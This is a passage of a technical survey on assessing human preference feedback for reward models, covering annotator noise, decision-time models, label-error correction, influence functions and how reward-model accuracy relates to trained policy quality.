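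Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, ran into this problem when five volunteers compared clips of a simulated robot arm opening a window. The interface displayed each clip's total reward, but only as a "soft reference", because people do not judge by reward alone. If most volunteers prefer the lower-scoring clip in a pair, the score may omit something they can see. Treating their answers as errors would then lower their β for noticing it. Christiano's Ant experiment also gives reason for caution, because human comparisons seemed to train a better robot than the true reward did.

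Short clips make the mismatch worse. In Pong, a player who has just hit an excellent shot may not score until after the clip ends. An annotator who prefers that clip to one with a lucky point is judging the play sensibly, but the choice counts as a mistake when the clips are ranked by points.

For calibration items, the researcher should therefore explain the scoring rule and ask people to apply it, as Ghosal and colleagues did. The interface should not display the scores, or β will mostly measure whether people can tell which number is larger. If the researcher asks for people's own preferences instead and finds a low β, they should review the disputed clips and talk with the annotators before removing their answers.

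## Using decision times

An annotator who slightly prefers clip A and one who strongly prefers it both click the same button, but the first will probably take longer. In psychological experiments, people tend to decide faster when they find one option clearly better. The time between seeing a comparison and answering it can therefore indicate how strong a preference is, and recording it takes no effort from the annotator. Public preference datasets usually lack response times, and *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) argues that future datasets should include them.

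### The drift-diffusion model

The drift-diffusion model is a standard psychological account of how quick choices between two options come about. It describes a choice between A and B in three steps:

1. The person takes in the options. During this "non-decision time", called reading time below, they do not yet weigh one against the other.
2. They start to gather evidence. The running total begins at zero and changes by μ per second on average, where μ is A's reward minus B's. Random noise also pushes it up and down.
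3. If the total reaches a barrier at +a, they choose A. If it reaches −a, they choose B.

The decision time covers only the second and third steps. The barrier a represents caution, since a person with a higher barrier needs more evidence before answering. With the noise set to a standard size, the model gives

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2aμ))

mean decision time = (a/μ) × tanh(aμ)

If the rewards are equal, the mean time is a². Counting a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, the mean choice is tanh(aμ), so dividing it by the mean time leaves something very simple:

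mean choice / mean decision time = μ/a

The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model with β = 2a. A cautious person has a higher β because noise is less likely to carry the evidence all the way to the wrong barrier.

The table shows what the model predicts for someone with a = 1.

| Reward difference μ | Picks the better option | Mean time (seconds) | Information in the choice alone | Information in choice and time |
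|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.25 |

The two strong preferences in the bottom rows lead to nearly the same choices, but the mean decision time for the stronger one is half as long. The last two columns give the Fisher information, which measures how precisely one answer determines μ if the researcher knows a. For near-ties, the decision time adds almost no information. At μ = 2, one answer with its decision time gives about as much information about μ as seven answers without times. A single decision time is still noisy, with a standard deviation of 0.32 seconds around a mean of 0.48 seconds at μ = 2.

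### From times to rewards

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) turned the ratio into a practical method in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*. For each pair of options, they count each choice as +1 for A or −1 for B, then divide the sum of the choices by the sum of the decision times. If 73 answers favour A, 27 favour B, and the 100 decisions took 92 seconds in total, the ratio is 46/92 = 0.5. A linear regression then finds the feature weights that best fit these ratios across all pairs. Summing before dividing matters because dividing each choice by its own time and averaging the results exaggerates the preference.

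This works best when each pair has many answers, which is rare in RLHF. Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, avoid the problem with a loss that applies to single answers:

loss = (time/2) × g² − choice × g

Here g is the model's current prediction of μ/a. For one answer, the loss is lowest when g equals the choice divided by the decision time, and over many answers to the same pair, it is lowest when g equals the sum of the choices divided by the sum of the times. A model that predicts g from the features of each pair can therefore learn from pairs that people judged only once. The method also works with other theories of decision-making, as long as one can calculate the expected ratio of choice to time.

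Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, train a second model to predict the mean time for each pair. A simple method would divide the mean choice by this prediction, so any error in the predicted time would go straight into the reward. They correct for this with a rough first estimate of the reward, taken from the choices alone. With a = 1, their loss is

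loss = (choice − (time − predicted time) × rough reward − reward × predicted time)²

where "reward" means the difference between the two options. Suppose μ is really 0.5 and the predicted time is 10% too long. The simple method gives 0.455. If the rough reward is 0.4, which is 20% too low, the corrected loss gives 0.491. The remaining error is about 2%, roughly the product of the two original errors. Statisticians call a loss with this property Neyman-orthogonal.

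#### Ranking instead of measuring

All these methods use the recorded seconds directly, whereas *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses only the order of the times. It sorts comparisons into groups within which times should be comparable, such as answers by the same annotator, and ranks each group from fastest to slowest. The reward model then learns to assign a larger reward difference between the two options in a comparison that was answered faster than others in its group.

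For example, suppose an annotator answers three comparisons in 1.2, 1.7 and 2.3 seconds. One reward model predicts differences of 1.7, 1.0 and 0.5 in favour of the chosen options, and another predicts 0.5, 1.0 and 1.7. Both have the same Bradley-Terry loss because they predict the same three differences in a different order. The ranking formula gives the observed order a probability of 16% under the first model and 4% under the second, so training favours the first. For a group with only one comparison, the loss reduces to the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, so answers without a usable time can stay in the dataset as groups of one.

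#### New people and mixed groups

In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) try to build a reward model that adapts to a new person without retraining. They give a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, a few of the person's comparisons and have it predict the next choice. They prove that a very simple transformer that sees only choices can remain inaccurate for some new people no matter how many examples it gets, and that adding decision times removes this error. The proof for decision times assumes that many people with identical preferences answer each comparison, so that their times can be averaged.

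Annotators usually differ in their preferences, and the simple ratio can then give the wrong answer. Suppose three people mildly prefer A (μ = 0.5), one strongly prefers B (μ = −4), and all have a = 1. The average preference is −0.625, in favour of B. But the mean choice is 0.10 and the mean time is 0.76 seconds, so the ratio is 0.13, in favour of A. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* presents an estimator that recovers the true average from choices and times, even when nobody knows who gave which answer. It assumes that all annotators have the same barrier. If some are merely hasty, they will seem to have stronger preferences, and their opinions will count for more.

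### Gains in simulations and with real people

Li, Zhang and colleagues fitted the drift-diffusion model to the choices and decision times of 112 people in three earlier experiments on snacks. They used each fitted model to simulate new answers, from which an algorithm tried to identify the simulated person's favourite option within a limited amount of answering time. Using decision times lowered the algorithm's error rate in the simulations based on all three experiments. However, the simulated people followed the drift-diffusion model perfectly, which real people may not.

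The table gives results from the later work. Regret is the reward lost by picking the worse option.

| Study | Source of the times | Measure | Choices only | Choices and times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sawarni and colleagues | Simulated | Regret | 0.373 | 0.304 |
| Kaufmann and colleagues | Simulated | Choices predicted correctly | 76.3% | 77.7% |
| Sun and colleagues | Simulated | Choices of a new kind of person predicted correctly | 69.4% | 87.5% |
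| Echenique and colleagues | 100 real people | Choices predicted correctly | 92.5% | 93.7% |
| Sun and colleagues | 42 real people | Choices of new people predicted correctly | 63.1% | 70.5% |

In simulations by Sawarni and colleagues, the correction mattered less than using decision times at all. The simple method already reduced regret to 0.315. The correction improved the accuracy of the reward values more than it improved regret. Their squared error was 17.1 with choices only, 11.8 with the simple method and 9.5 with the corrected one. Sawarni and colleagues also ran a test on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of real people's preferences between generated images, but they simulated both the choices and the times.

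The gain shown in the table for Kaufmann and colleagues comes from simulated people who followed the drift-diffusion model. The gain was about four percentage points when the simulated times were less noisy. Across their simulations, the method matched the Bradley-Terry model's performance with 61% to 83% of the data.

Echenique and colleagues studied 100 real people who chose between some money now and ten dollars later. For each person, the researchers trained a model on 100 choices and tested it on about 40 more. With decision times included, the model correctly predicted roughly one more choice in 80, or half a choice per person. Including times also made almost 90% of participants appear more patient. About 95% of the observed times fell within one standard deviation of the predicted mean. The researchers count this as a success, but only around 80% should have fallen in that range if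 the drift-diffusion model were right, so people's times evidently varied less than the model predicts.

Sun and colleagues took their real data from one of the snack experiments. Using decision times raised their transformer's accuracy by 7.4 percentage points when it had 16 examples from the new people, but by only 2.4 points when it had 4. In the simulations, using times reduced accuracy from 92.5% to 90.5% for people like those in the training data.

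Choices about snacks and small sums of money are quick and concern people's own tastes. In the only test on real chatbot comparisons, decision times gave no useful signal of preference strength. Kaufmann and colleagues used the times recorded for MultiPref, where 227 crowdworkers had compared answers, and ranked them only within one annotator and among texts of similar length. The ranking method itself worked when the researchers replaced times with the agreement among each comparison's four annotators, raising the reward model's score on RewardBench 2, a standard test, by 3.0 percentage points. They suspect that the times were uninformative because they included the time people spent answering MultiPref's extra questions about how strong their preference was, which aspects it concerned and why they held it.

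### Cleaning logged times

The MultiPref result suggests that a log should record when a person first picks an option, separately from when they submit the whole form. Because of the remaining problems, the times also need some cleaning before use.

It helps to subtract reading time from decision times, because leaving it in makes all preferences look weaker, especially strong ones. In the three snack experiments, estimated reading time averaged between 0.37 and 0.75 seconds. With a = 1, leaving in 0.3 seconds means a true μ of 0.5 is estimated as 0.38, and a true μ of 2 as 1.23. The estimates are still in the right order, which may be why Li, Zhang and colleagues found that their algorithm picked favourites about as well without the subtraction.

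Sawarni and colleagues seem to be mistaken in stating that a small error in reading time barely affects their corrected loss. A constant error shifts the recorded and predicted times equally. The correction depends on the difference between them, so it cannot remove the error.

**Decision times need to be adjusted for text length.** If reading time varies between pairs, even their order can be wrong. Adding two seconds of reading to a pair with μ = 2 lowers its estimate to 0.39, below a short pair with μ = 0.5. Two answers of 150 words each take 72 seconds to read at 250 words a minute, so misjudging someone's reading speed by 10% shifts the estimated decision time by 7 seconds, which is longer than Christiano's contractors needed to compare two video clips. A researcher can fit a line for each person that predicts response time from word count, and use how far each response time lies above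 or below it. Kaufmann and colleagues instead sorted the texts into eight groups by length and compared times only within a group.

For video, decision time can be measured from the end of the second clip. But some people decide while that clip is still playing, so a time near zero may only mean that they decided early.

**Decision times are best compared within one person and session.** In drift-diffusion simulations by Kaufmann and colleagues, the reward model predicted 77.7% of choices correctly when they ranked times within each simulated annotator and 69.9% when they ranked everyone's times together. Ignoring times gave 76.3%, so comparing them across people was worse than not using them. The simulated annotators probably differed in speed more than most real ones do, but real annotators would plausibly show an effect in the same direction. People may also speed up or slow down over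 a session, and some interfaces take longer to use than others, so each group of ranked times should contain only one person's answers from the same session and interface version.

**Handling pauses.** If someone stops to answer the door, the log may record a two-minute decision. For one of the snack experiments, Li, Zhang and colleagues dropped answers faster than 0.2 seconds or more than five standard deviations slower than the mean, which left 167 to 170 answers per person. The upper limit is useless for short sessions because a long pause also inflates the standard deviation. With fewer than 27 answers, no single time can be five standard deviations above the mean. A limit based on the person's median time avoids this problem.

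Sawarni and colleagues instead cap very long times at a fixed maximum, which introduces a small bias. Ranking the times also limits the effect of a pause, which can at most put an answer last in its group. The log can also record when the browser window loses focus, but this misses people whose attention drifts while the window stays active. Li, Zhang and colleagues suggest eye-tracking to detect such lapses, though few annotation projects could afford it. A choice may still be good even if its time is unusable, so the researcher should delete only the time.

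### Clear preference or carelessness?

In the drift-diffusion model, people answer quickly either because the difference in reward is large or because their barrier is low. A person with barrier a = 1 and drift μ = 2 and a person with a = 0.7 and μ = 0.3 both take 0.48 seconds on average, but the first picks the better option 98% of the time and the second 60%. A researcher who sees one quick answer and doesn't know which option is better cannot tell which of the two gave it.

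Calibration items can, if some are easy and some are hard. The table uses μ = 2 for the easy items and μ = 0.5 for the hard ones.

| Annotator | Easy items | Hard items |
|---|---|---|
| Careful (a = 1) | 98% correct in 0.48 seconds | 73% correct in 0.92 seconds |
| Hasty (a = 0.5) | 88% correct in 0.19 seconds | 62% correct in 0.24 seconds |
| Clicking without looking | 50% correct | 50% correct in about the same time |

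Careful annotators take considerably longer on hard items than on easy ones. Hasty annotators slow down only slightly on hard items, and they make more mistakes than careful annotators on both hard and easy items. Annotators who click without looking get even the easy items wrong half the time. If a group's decision times on calibration items do not fall as the known gap in reward grows, there is little reason to treat its short decision times on other items as a sign of strong preferences.

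Decision times can also show why two people with the same β make mistakes. Suppose Anna and Ben both get 80% of calibration items right at the same gap in reward, but Anna takes 0.87 seconds on average and Ben takes 3.46. Their accuracy implies that aμ is 0.69 for both. The ratio of mean choice to mean time gives μ/a, which is 0.69 for Anna and 0.17 for Ben. Solving for a and μ gives Anna a barrier a of 1 and a μ of 0.69, and Ben a barrier of 2 and a μ of 0.35. Ben sees the difference only half as clearly and makes up for it by deliberating longer. If Anna were as cautious as Ben, she would get 94% right. Asking Ben to take more time would help less than showing him clearer clips.

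This calculation relies on the model being right, and one easy check is to compare how long right and wrong answers take. In the basic version, wrong answers to an item take as long on average as right ones. Echenique and colleagues note that people's errors on difficult tasks are often faster. An extended version explains this by letting the evidence start at a random point instead of zero, so the person sometimes begins close to the wrong barrier. If errors on calibration items are much faster than correct answers, the simple formulas above are unreliable.

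When items have no right answers, repeating them is the best available way to check an annotator's response times. In the drift-diffusion model, a person with one of the non-attitudes that Ghafouri and colleagues describe has a drift rate (μ) of zero and should therefore answer slowly. But someone who does not care may answer quickly, and a method that uses response times will then treat the indifference as a strong preference. If an annotator's quickest answers are also the ones that change when items are repeated, it is safer to leave that person's times out of the training data.

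## Judging feedback by the reward model trained on it

Agreement, β and decision times describe the feedback itself. Researchers can also ask what a reward model learns from it. If a reward model trained on labels from interface A recognises good answers more often than one trained on labels from interface B, interface A has probably produced more useful feedback. (A label here is the recorded answer to one comparison.)

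### One reward model for each part of the log

1. Split the log by the factor of interest, such as interface, expertise or time since the last break.
2. Cut every part to the same number of labels, because a reward model usually improves with more data even if the labels are no better. The number of annotators should match too.
3. Use the same items in every part where possible, to avoid confounding.
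4. Train several reward models on each part, all with the same starting model and settings but with different random seeds, which determine things like the order of the training data.
5. Test all of them on one common set of items that none of them trained on and whose answers the researcher trusts.

The trusted answers can come from a game's score, calibration items, or experts who discuss each item until they agree. On matters of taste, the test only measures how closely each reward model matches the experts' judgments.

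Training reward models with different seeds shows how much the result depends on chance, but all the models still learn from the same people. To check whether the result would hold for other annotators, a researcher can split the 40 users of an interface into four groups of ten and train a reward model on each group's labels.

Since both models are tested on the same items, only the items that one gets right and the other gets wrong show which model is more accurate. Suppose that out of 1,000 items, A's model alone is right on 60 and B's model alone is right on 40. A leads by 20 items, with a standard error of about √100 = 10, so z is 2. If both models were about 80% accurate, a test that ignored the pairing would give a z of only 1.1.

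### Why a part's own labels make a poor test

It is tempting to keep back some of each group's labels and test the group's reward model on those. Suppose one group is careful but makes random mistakes on 20% of items, and another always picks the longer answer, which is the better one 70% of the time. The numbers are invented:

| Reward model trained on | Accuracy on the group's own labels | Accuracy on the trusted set |
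|---|---|---|
| Careful group | 71% | 85% |
| Group that picks the longer answer | 100% | 70% |

The second reward model predicts its own annotators perfectly because it only has to learn to measure length. The first is better but scores lower because many of its test labels are wrong.

To see how large this effect is, let a be the share of items on which the reward model is right, and e the share of wrong test labels. With two options, the model matches the label when both are right or both are wrong:

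observed accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

A model that is right 90% of the time therefore scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% when 20% of the test labels are wrong. Even a perfect model would score only 80%. If calibration items have provided an estimate of e, the researcher can turn the formula round:

a = (observed accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e)

These formulas assume that every item has a right answer and that the reward model's mistakes are unrelated to the mistakes in the labels. The second condition would hold if labels were flipped at random at the same rate on every item, but real errors are rarely that uniform. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that annotators disagree more on ambiguous prompts than on clear ones. Suppose half the items are easy and neither the annotators nor the model make errors on them, while on the other half the labels are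 wrong 40% of the time and the model 20%. The averages are still e = 20% and a = 90%, but the observed accuracy is 78%, and the correction would put the model's accuracy at 97% instead of 90%. If the annotators and the model share a bias, as in the example about length, the observed accuracy can even exceed the supposed maximum of 1 − e.

Noise in a common test set is less harmful because it affects every model, but it makes the differences between them look smaller. Two models that are right 90% and 85% of the time score 74% and 71% if 20% of the labels are randomly wrong. Detecting the smaller gap equally reliably takes about 2.8 times as many test items. Researchers can avoid both problems by keeping the errors out of the test set. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) does this by simulating different levels of corruption in the training labels and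 testing every model on clean data. More corruption led to higher regret.

### Quantity against quality

Equal label counts are right for comparing the quality of two sources, but someone with a fixed budget also needs to know whether many cheap labels are worth more than a few careful ones. Suppose an option would win 60% of comparisons if there were no labeling mistakes. If a fraction e = 0.2 of labels are flipped at random, it wins 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56%. The flips multiply its lead over an even split by 1 − 2e, reducing it from 10 percentage points to 6. The margin of error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, so detecting the smaller lead takes (10/6)² ≈ 2.8 times as many. A label with error rate e is therefore worth about (1 − 2e)² error-free labels.

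| Labels | Error rate | Worth of each label | Equivalent clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20% | 0.36 | 21.6 |
| 100 | 30% | 0.16 | 16 |
| 150 | 30% | 0.16 | 24 |

The 60 careful labels produce a better reward model than 100 careless ones, but a worse one than 150. They are about as good as 135 careless labels, so careful labels are better value if each costs less than 2.25 times as much as a careless one.

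The same factor appears in a theorem by Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*. They studied Direct Preference Optimization, which skips the reward model, and assumed that labels flip at random at a known rate ε. For a simplified chatbot with d parameters and n labels, they proved that the shortfall from the best possible behaviour is at most of the order

(1 / (1 − 2ε)) × √(d/n)

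To keep this limit constant as ε rises, n must grow in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)². The theorem gives only an upper limit, so it supports the rule but doesn't prove that large neural networks follow it.

The result also depends on a corrected loss:

corrected loss = ((1 − ε) × loss for the recorded label − ε × loss for the opposite label) / (1 − 2ε)

At ε = 0.2, the corrected loss is 1.33 times the ordinary loss minus 0.33 times the loss for the opposite answer. Its average over the random flips equals the loss on the true labels. It worked better than the ordinary loss on noisy data in experiments with film reviews and chatbot conversations.

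The rule is most accurate for near-ties. When an option would win 90% of clean comparisons, a label with 20% random flips carries about 0.17 times the information of a clean one, less than half the rule's estimate. The rule's error rate covers only mistakes beyond the ordinary uncertainty of the Bradley-Terry model. Error rates from calibration items also include that uncertainty, so using them unadjusted in the rule can undervalue labels on difficult pairs.

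By this rule, collecting several judgements of the same item for training data can be a poor use of money. If three people with a 30% error rate judge one item independently, their majority is wrong 21.6% of the time, and the combined label is worth 0.32 clean ones. If each person judged a different item, their three labels would together be worth 0.48 clean ones. Repeated judgements are still necessary for measuring agreement.

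#### Errors that lean one way

The rule fails when errors are systematic. If annotators always pick the longer answer and are wrong 20% of the time, the rule implies that 1,000 of their labels are as useful as 360 clean ones. But the reward model will learn to prefer length, and more labels from these annotators would only strengthen that preference.

*ABC-Align* (2026) describes a simulation that separates the two kinds of error. The true reward is a weighted sum of 20 features. One set of labels comes from the true weights with random noise added to each comparison, and the other comes from a biased teacher with different weights. With enough labels, the random noise averages out and a model can recover the true ranking, but a model trained on the biased teacher's labels learns the teacher's weights instead.

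*A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) finds the same split in its error bound. The sampling error shrinks as the dataset grows. The other term is of order √α, where α is the share of labels that have been corrupted, whether or not at random, and more data of the same quality does not remove it. Halving that term requires cutting the corrupted share to a quarter of its original size.

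Random errors can do more harm than systematic ones. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that randomly corrupting 25% of labels lowered average accuracy on RewardBench, a public test for reward models, from 84.3% to 80.4%. With systematic shifts in the labels, accuracy stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%. Systematic errors do the most harm when they change which option wins, which doesn't happen if everyone writes "much better" where they mean "slightly better".

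### Tracing errors to individual labels

Splitting the log can reveal that one interface produced worse labels, but not which labels did the damage. An influence function estimates how the reward model's loss on a chosen validation set would change if one training label counted slightly more. It does so without retraining the model:

influence = −(validation gradient) × H⁻¹ × (label gradient)

Each gradient measures how much a small change in each parameter would change the loss. The Hessian matrix, H, describes how strongly the training data as a whole constrain the parameters. A label with positive influence increases the validation loss, so it is probably harmful for whatever the validation set measures.

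For example, a reward model might have a single parameter, the reward for each extra 100 words, and train on 1,000 pairs of answers that differ by 100 words. Annotators chose the longer answer in half of the pairs, so the parameter settles at zero. In the validation set, the shorter answer is always better. Removing one label that favours the longer answer moves the parameter to about −0.002 and lowers the validation loss by about 0.001. Removing one that favours the shorter answer raises the loss by the same amount. The formula gives these two labels influences of +1 and −1, and dividing by the 1,000 labels gives the estimated size of each change in loss.

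*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to a reward model with 42 million trainable parameters. The exact H would have had more than a quadrillion entries, so the paper used an approximation and compressed each label's gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. The calculation took about 11 hours for 100,000 labels, compared with 29 hours for an earlier method.

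#### Finding planted errors

To test the method, Min and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset and flipped some labels to favour longer answers. In a second set of 15,000, they flipped labels to favour flattering answers. They then measured each label's influence on validation pairs in which the better answer was the shorter or less flattering one. The scores in the table are AUC values, which give the probability that a randomly chosen flipped label looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen unflipped one, with 0.5 being no better than guessing.

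| Planted bias | Labels flipped | Influence function | Other scoring methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 6.56% | 0.80 | 0.58–0.62 |
| Flattery | 4.17% | 0.71 | 0.53–0.59 |

The other methods used the reward model's uncertainty about a label or the label's distance from the validation examples. Influence functions clearly beat them, but an AUC of 0.80 still means many false alarms when errors are rare. At the threshold that caught 80% of the planted length errors, the method also flagged 34% of the untouched labels. That is about 790 planted errors among some 5,500 flagged labels, or one in seven. (Some of the untouched labels were probably wrong as well.)

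#### Checking real labels

Min and colleagues also ran the method on the original labels and had four people, two of them co-authors, judge the 100 most suspicious ones without seeing the recorded answers. In the length test, they judged 47 to be wrong, 38 right and 15 ties. By comparison, the researchers judged 13 of 100 labels drawn at random from the whole set to be wrong. They did not sample unflagged labels separately, but the error rate among those must be almost the same, since the flagged labels make up less than 1% of the 15,000.

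The flagged labels were therefore wrong about 3.6 times as often. For flattery, the figures were 55 and 33, a ratio of only 1.7. If 13% of all labels in the length test are wrong, the dataset contains about 1,950 errors, and correcting the top 100 flagged labels would remove about 47 of them.

A better control would also be a random sample of only those labels that favour the longer answer. The method uses a validation set for length to find labels that favour long answers, so the flagged group probably contains far more of them than a random sample of all labels would. Comparing the flagged group with the better control would show how much the method adds to a simple count of words.

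#### The choice of validation set

Influence functions find labels that conflict with the validation set, even if that set is wrong. When Min and colleagues replaced the concise validation answers with pairs in which the longer answer was better, the AUC for planted length errors fell to 0.20, meaning that the planted errors generally ranked as less suspicious than the untouched labels. With concise examples from a different dataset, the AUC was 0.62. Performance levelled off at around 50 validation examples for length and 100 for flattery, so the validation set can be small.

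They also flipped the most suspicious labels and retrained the reward model. In the length test, accuracy rose from 50% to 64% on pairs where the shorter answer was better, but fell from 45% to 38% on pairs where the longer answer was better. Weighted by the size of the two groups, overall accuracy went from 47% to 49%, which is about chance. The flips evidently made the model rate shorter answers higher more often, but they did not produce a good reward model.

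In a separate simulation, Min and colleagues represented a non-expert labeler, Bob, as a formula that weighed correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Bob's labels initially matched those of an expert, Alice, 73% of the time. Using influence scores to adjust his weights raised his label accuracy by 15.8%, but raised the accuracy of the reward model trained on his labels by only 2.2%. Because Bob was simulated, the experiment does not test whether a person could learn from such scores.

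Researchers can then average the influence scores by annotator, interface or hour of the session, and investigate any group whose average is clearly harmful. The scores estimate the effect of small changes, so their sum may not match the effect of removing hundreds of similar labels at once. Retraining the reward model without the group is a more reliable check.

### Which items to train on

The same procedure can test whether items that people agree on make better training data. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) trained reward models on four sets of 2,000 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. One set had the comparisons with the highest agreement, one had those with the lowest, one had a mixture of agreement levels, and one was a random sample. The paper tested the models on the same 1,267 comparisons.

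The reward model trained on the mixture was the most accurate, and the one trained on the low-agreement set was the least accurate by a clear margin. When Gooding and Mansoor used the reward models to train a small summariser, the mixture again gave the best results, with summaries that shared the most words and phrases with reference summaries. They suggest that people agree most when one summary is obviously better, and that a model trained only on such pairs learns superficial differences.

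The best training set also depended on which quality experts were rating. On a separate collection of news summaries, scores from the reward model trained on the mixture correlated best with experts' ratings of coherence (a rank correlation of 0.54, against 0.35 for the high-agreement set). For factual consistency, the model trained on the high-agreement set was far ahead, at 0.75 against 0.35.

This is early evidence from one dataset, and Gooding and Mansoor report no repeated runs. The random set was also similar to the mixture, because the original data already had varied agreement. Each training set contained different summaries, so properties of the items other than agreement could also explain the results.

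A later paper, *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, seems at first to recommend the opposite. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on all their data, used it to predict the reward gap for each pair, and trained a second one only on the pairs with the largest gaps. They then trained chatbots with these reward models and had GPT-4 compare the chatbots' answers with the answers people preferred in the dataset.

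| Starting model | Win rate with all the data | Best win rate with large gaps only | Share of data kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLaMA 3B | 65% | 70% | 40% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80% | 90% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 64% | 75% | 50% |

Lin and colleagues picked the best share after seeing the results, which makes the method look somewhat better than it is. Still, filtered data beat random samples of the same size at nearly every share.

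The two findings are more compatible than the recommendations suggest. Dropping the most doubtful items seems to help, as long as more than the obvious ones remain. Gooding and Mansoor got their worst results with low-agreement items, and the small-gap items that Lin and colleagues removed also had unreliable labels. When GPT-4 judged a sample, it agreed with the recorded label less than half the time in the fifth of items with the smallest gaps and 83% of the time in the fifth with the largest. But keeping too little data reduced performance again, and Lin and colleagues think this was because the reward model learned too simple a preference.

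A selection rule can change the quality of the labels as well as the difficulty of the items. In *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025), two rules each picked a different tenth of the same dataset, and GPT-4 agreed with the labels more often in one subset than in the other. Comparing such subsets can show whether hard or easy items are better only if the labels are equally reliable.

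### When accuracy predicts the policy's performance

Lin and colleagues found large differences between their chatbots even though the reward models trained on filtered and random data had similar accuracy on test comparisons. This is a problem for judging feedback by the reward model trained on it, since the purpose of a reward model is to train a policy.

Accuracy is most useful when the policy stays fixed and the reward model only picks the policy's best answer. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a test in which a reward model usually has to find the one good answer among four. They then had a chatbot write 16 answers to each question in several other tests and let each of 113 reward models choose one. A reward model's score on RewardBench 2 correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of its choices.

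In reinforcement learning, the score was much less predictive. Malik and colleagues trained the same chatbot with 17 reward models. Very low scores were a warning sign, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similarly good chatbots. Some with high scores failed because they came from a different family of language models than the chatbot or were trained on different kinds of prompts than it was.

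*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), by Shang, Strauss and colleagues, compares 13 reward models on four chatbots. The correlation between the reward models' accuracy and the chatbots' improvement was below 0.4 and sometimes negative. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can predict individual preferences, reports weak correlations even for picking the best answer. *R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that write an explanation before choosing, and also finds that accuracy predicted little.

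| Work | Use of the reward model | Correlation between accuracy and result |
|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | Picking the best of 16 answers | 0.87 |
| *Personalized RewardBench* | Picking the best answer | 0.26 |
| *Personalized RewardBench* | Reinforcement learning | 0.37 |
| Shang and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Below 0.4, sometimes negative |
| *R-Align* | Reinforcement learning | 0.22 to 0.38 |

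Some of these low values are weak evidence about accuracy in general. The rank correlations in *Personalized RewardBench* exactly match values possible when ranking six reward models, and with so few models they could be due to chance. On one of the tests in *R-Align*, all the reward models scored between 73% and 76%, a range too narrow for accuracy to predict much. A score based on both accuracy and a check of the explanations had a correlation of 0.95 with the results on that test.

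#### Why a more accurate model can teach worse

The first section described one reason: a reward model can rank answers correctly but give them such similar scores that the policy hardly learns. Shang and colleagues add that some mistakes do no harm and others even help. In their simplest theoretical setting, training raises an answer's score inside the policy in proportion to

probability of the answer × (its reward − the average reward)

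Suppose a chatbot gives an excellent answer (reward 1) 1% of the time, a mediocre one (0.5) 30% of the time and a useless one (0) otherwise. The average reward is 0.16. The push towards the mediocre answer is 0.3 × (0.5 − 0.16) = 0.102, while the push towards the excellent one is only 0.01 × (1 − 0.16) = 0.0084. Training may therefore get stuck on the mediocre answer for a long time. If the reward model mistakenly gives the mediocre answer 0, the average falls to 0.01, and only the excellent answer still gets a positive push.

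Errors usually matter little if they concern answers that the policy almost never gives or answers scored below the average. Shang and colleagues therefore propose a "harm-aware" accuracy that does not penalize a wrong ranking if all the worse answers score below the policy's average. It usually predicted improvement better than plain accuracy did, but its correlation with improvement also stayed below 0.4. They used another reward model as the ground truth, so these results depend partly on how well that model represents human judgement.

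#### Whose answers the test contains

Razin and colleagues found that accuracy depends heavily on who wrote the test answers. They trained one reward model on answers from the chatbot they wanted to improve and another on answers from a public dataset:

| Reward model trained on | Accuracy on the chatbot's answers | Accuracy on the public dataset |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot's answers | 66% | 63% |
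| The public dataset | 59% | 76% |

On the public data, the second model would score 13 percentage points higher. In their experiments, reward models that did well on such data but poorly on the chatbot's own answers were bad for training, and chatbots tended to exploit their errors. Shang and colleagues similarly found that a reward model's accuracy on the prompts used to train the chatbot was a much better predictor than its accuracy on RewardBench 2.

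A feedback study should therefore draw its trusted test items from the policy that the reward model will train. If the study also trains the same starting model on the same items for every part of the log, differences in model family and prompts cannot distort the comparison, as they can in studies of public reward models. Accuracy may then be a better guide than the low correlations suggest, but these experiments did not test that case.

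The most reliable check is to train a policy with each reward model. In a game or simulation, the researcher can compare the agents' points. For chatbots, people can judge the answers without knowing which policy wrote them. But each trained policy counts as only one data point, a problem that also limited the groupwise-comparison study. To train fewer policies, the researcher can first compare many reward models on the trusted set, then train policies with several from each part of the log, including some with only average accuracy.

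## Effects of the person: knowledge, background and fatigue

If experts get fewer calibration items right than novices, or everyone's accuracy drops after the first hour, the cause may be the people or the items they received. A mixed-effects regression estimates the effect of a personal factor while accounting for differences in people's overall accuracy and in item difficulty.

### Testing a personal factor in the log

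For calibration items, a suitable equation is

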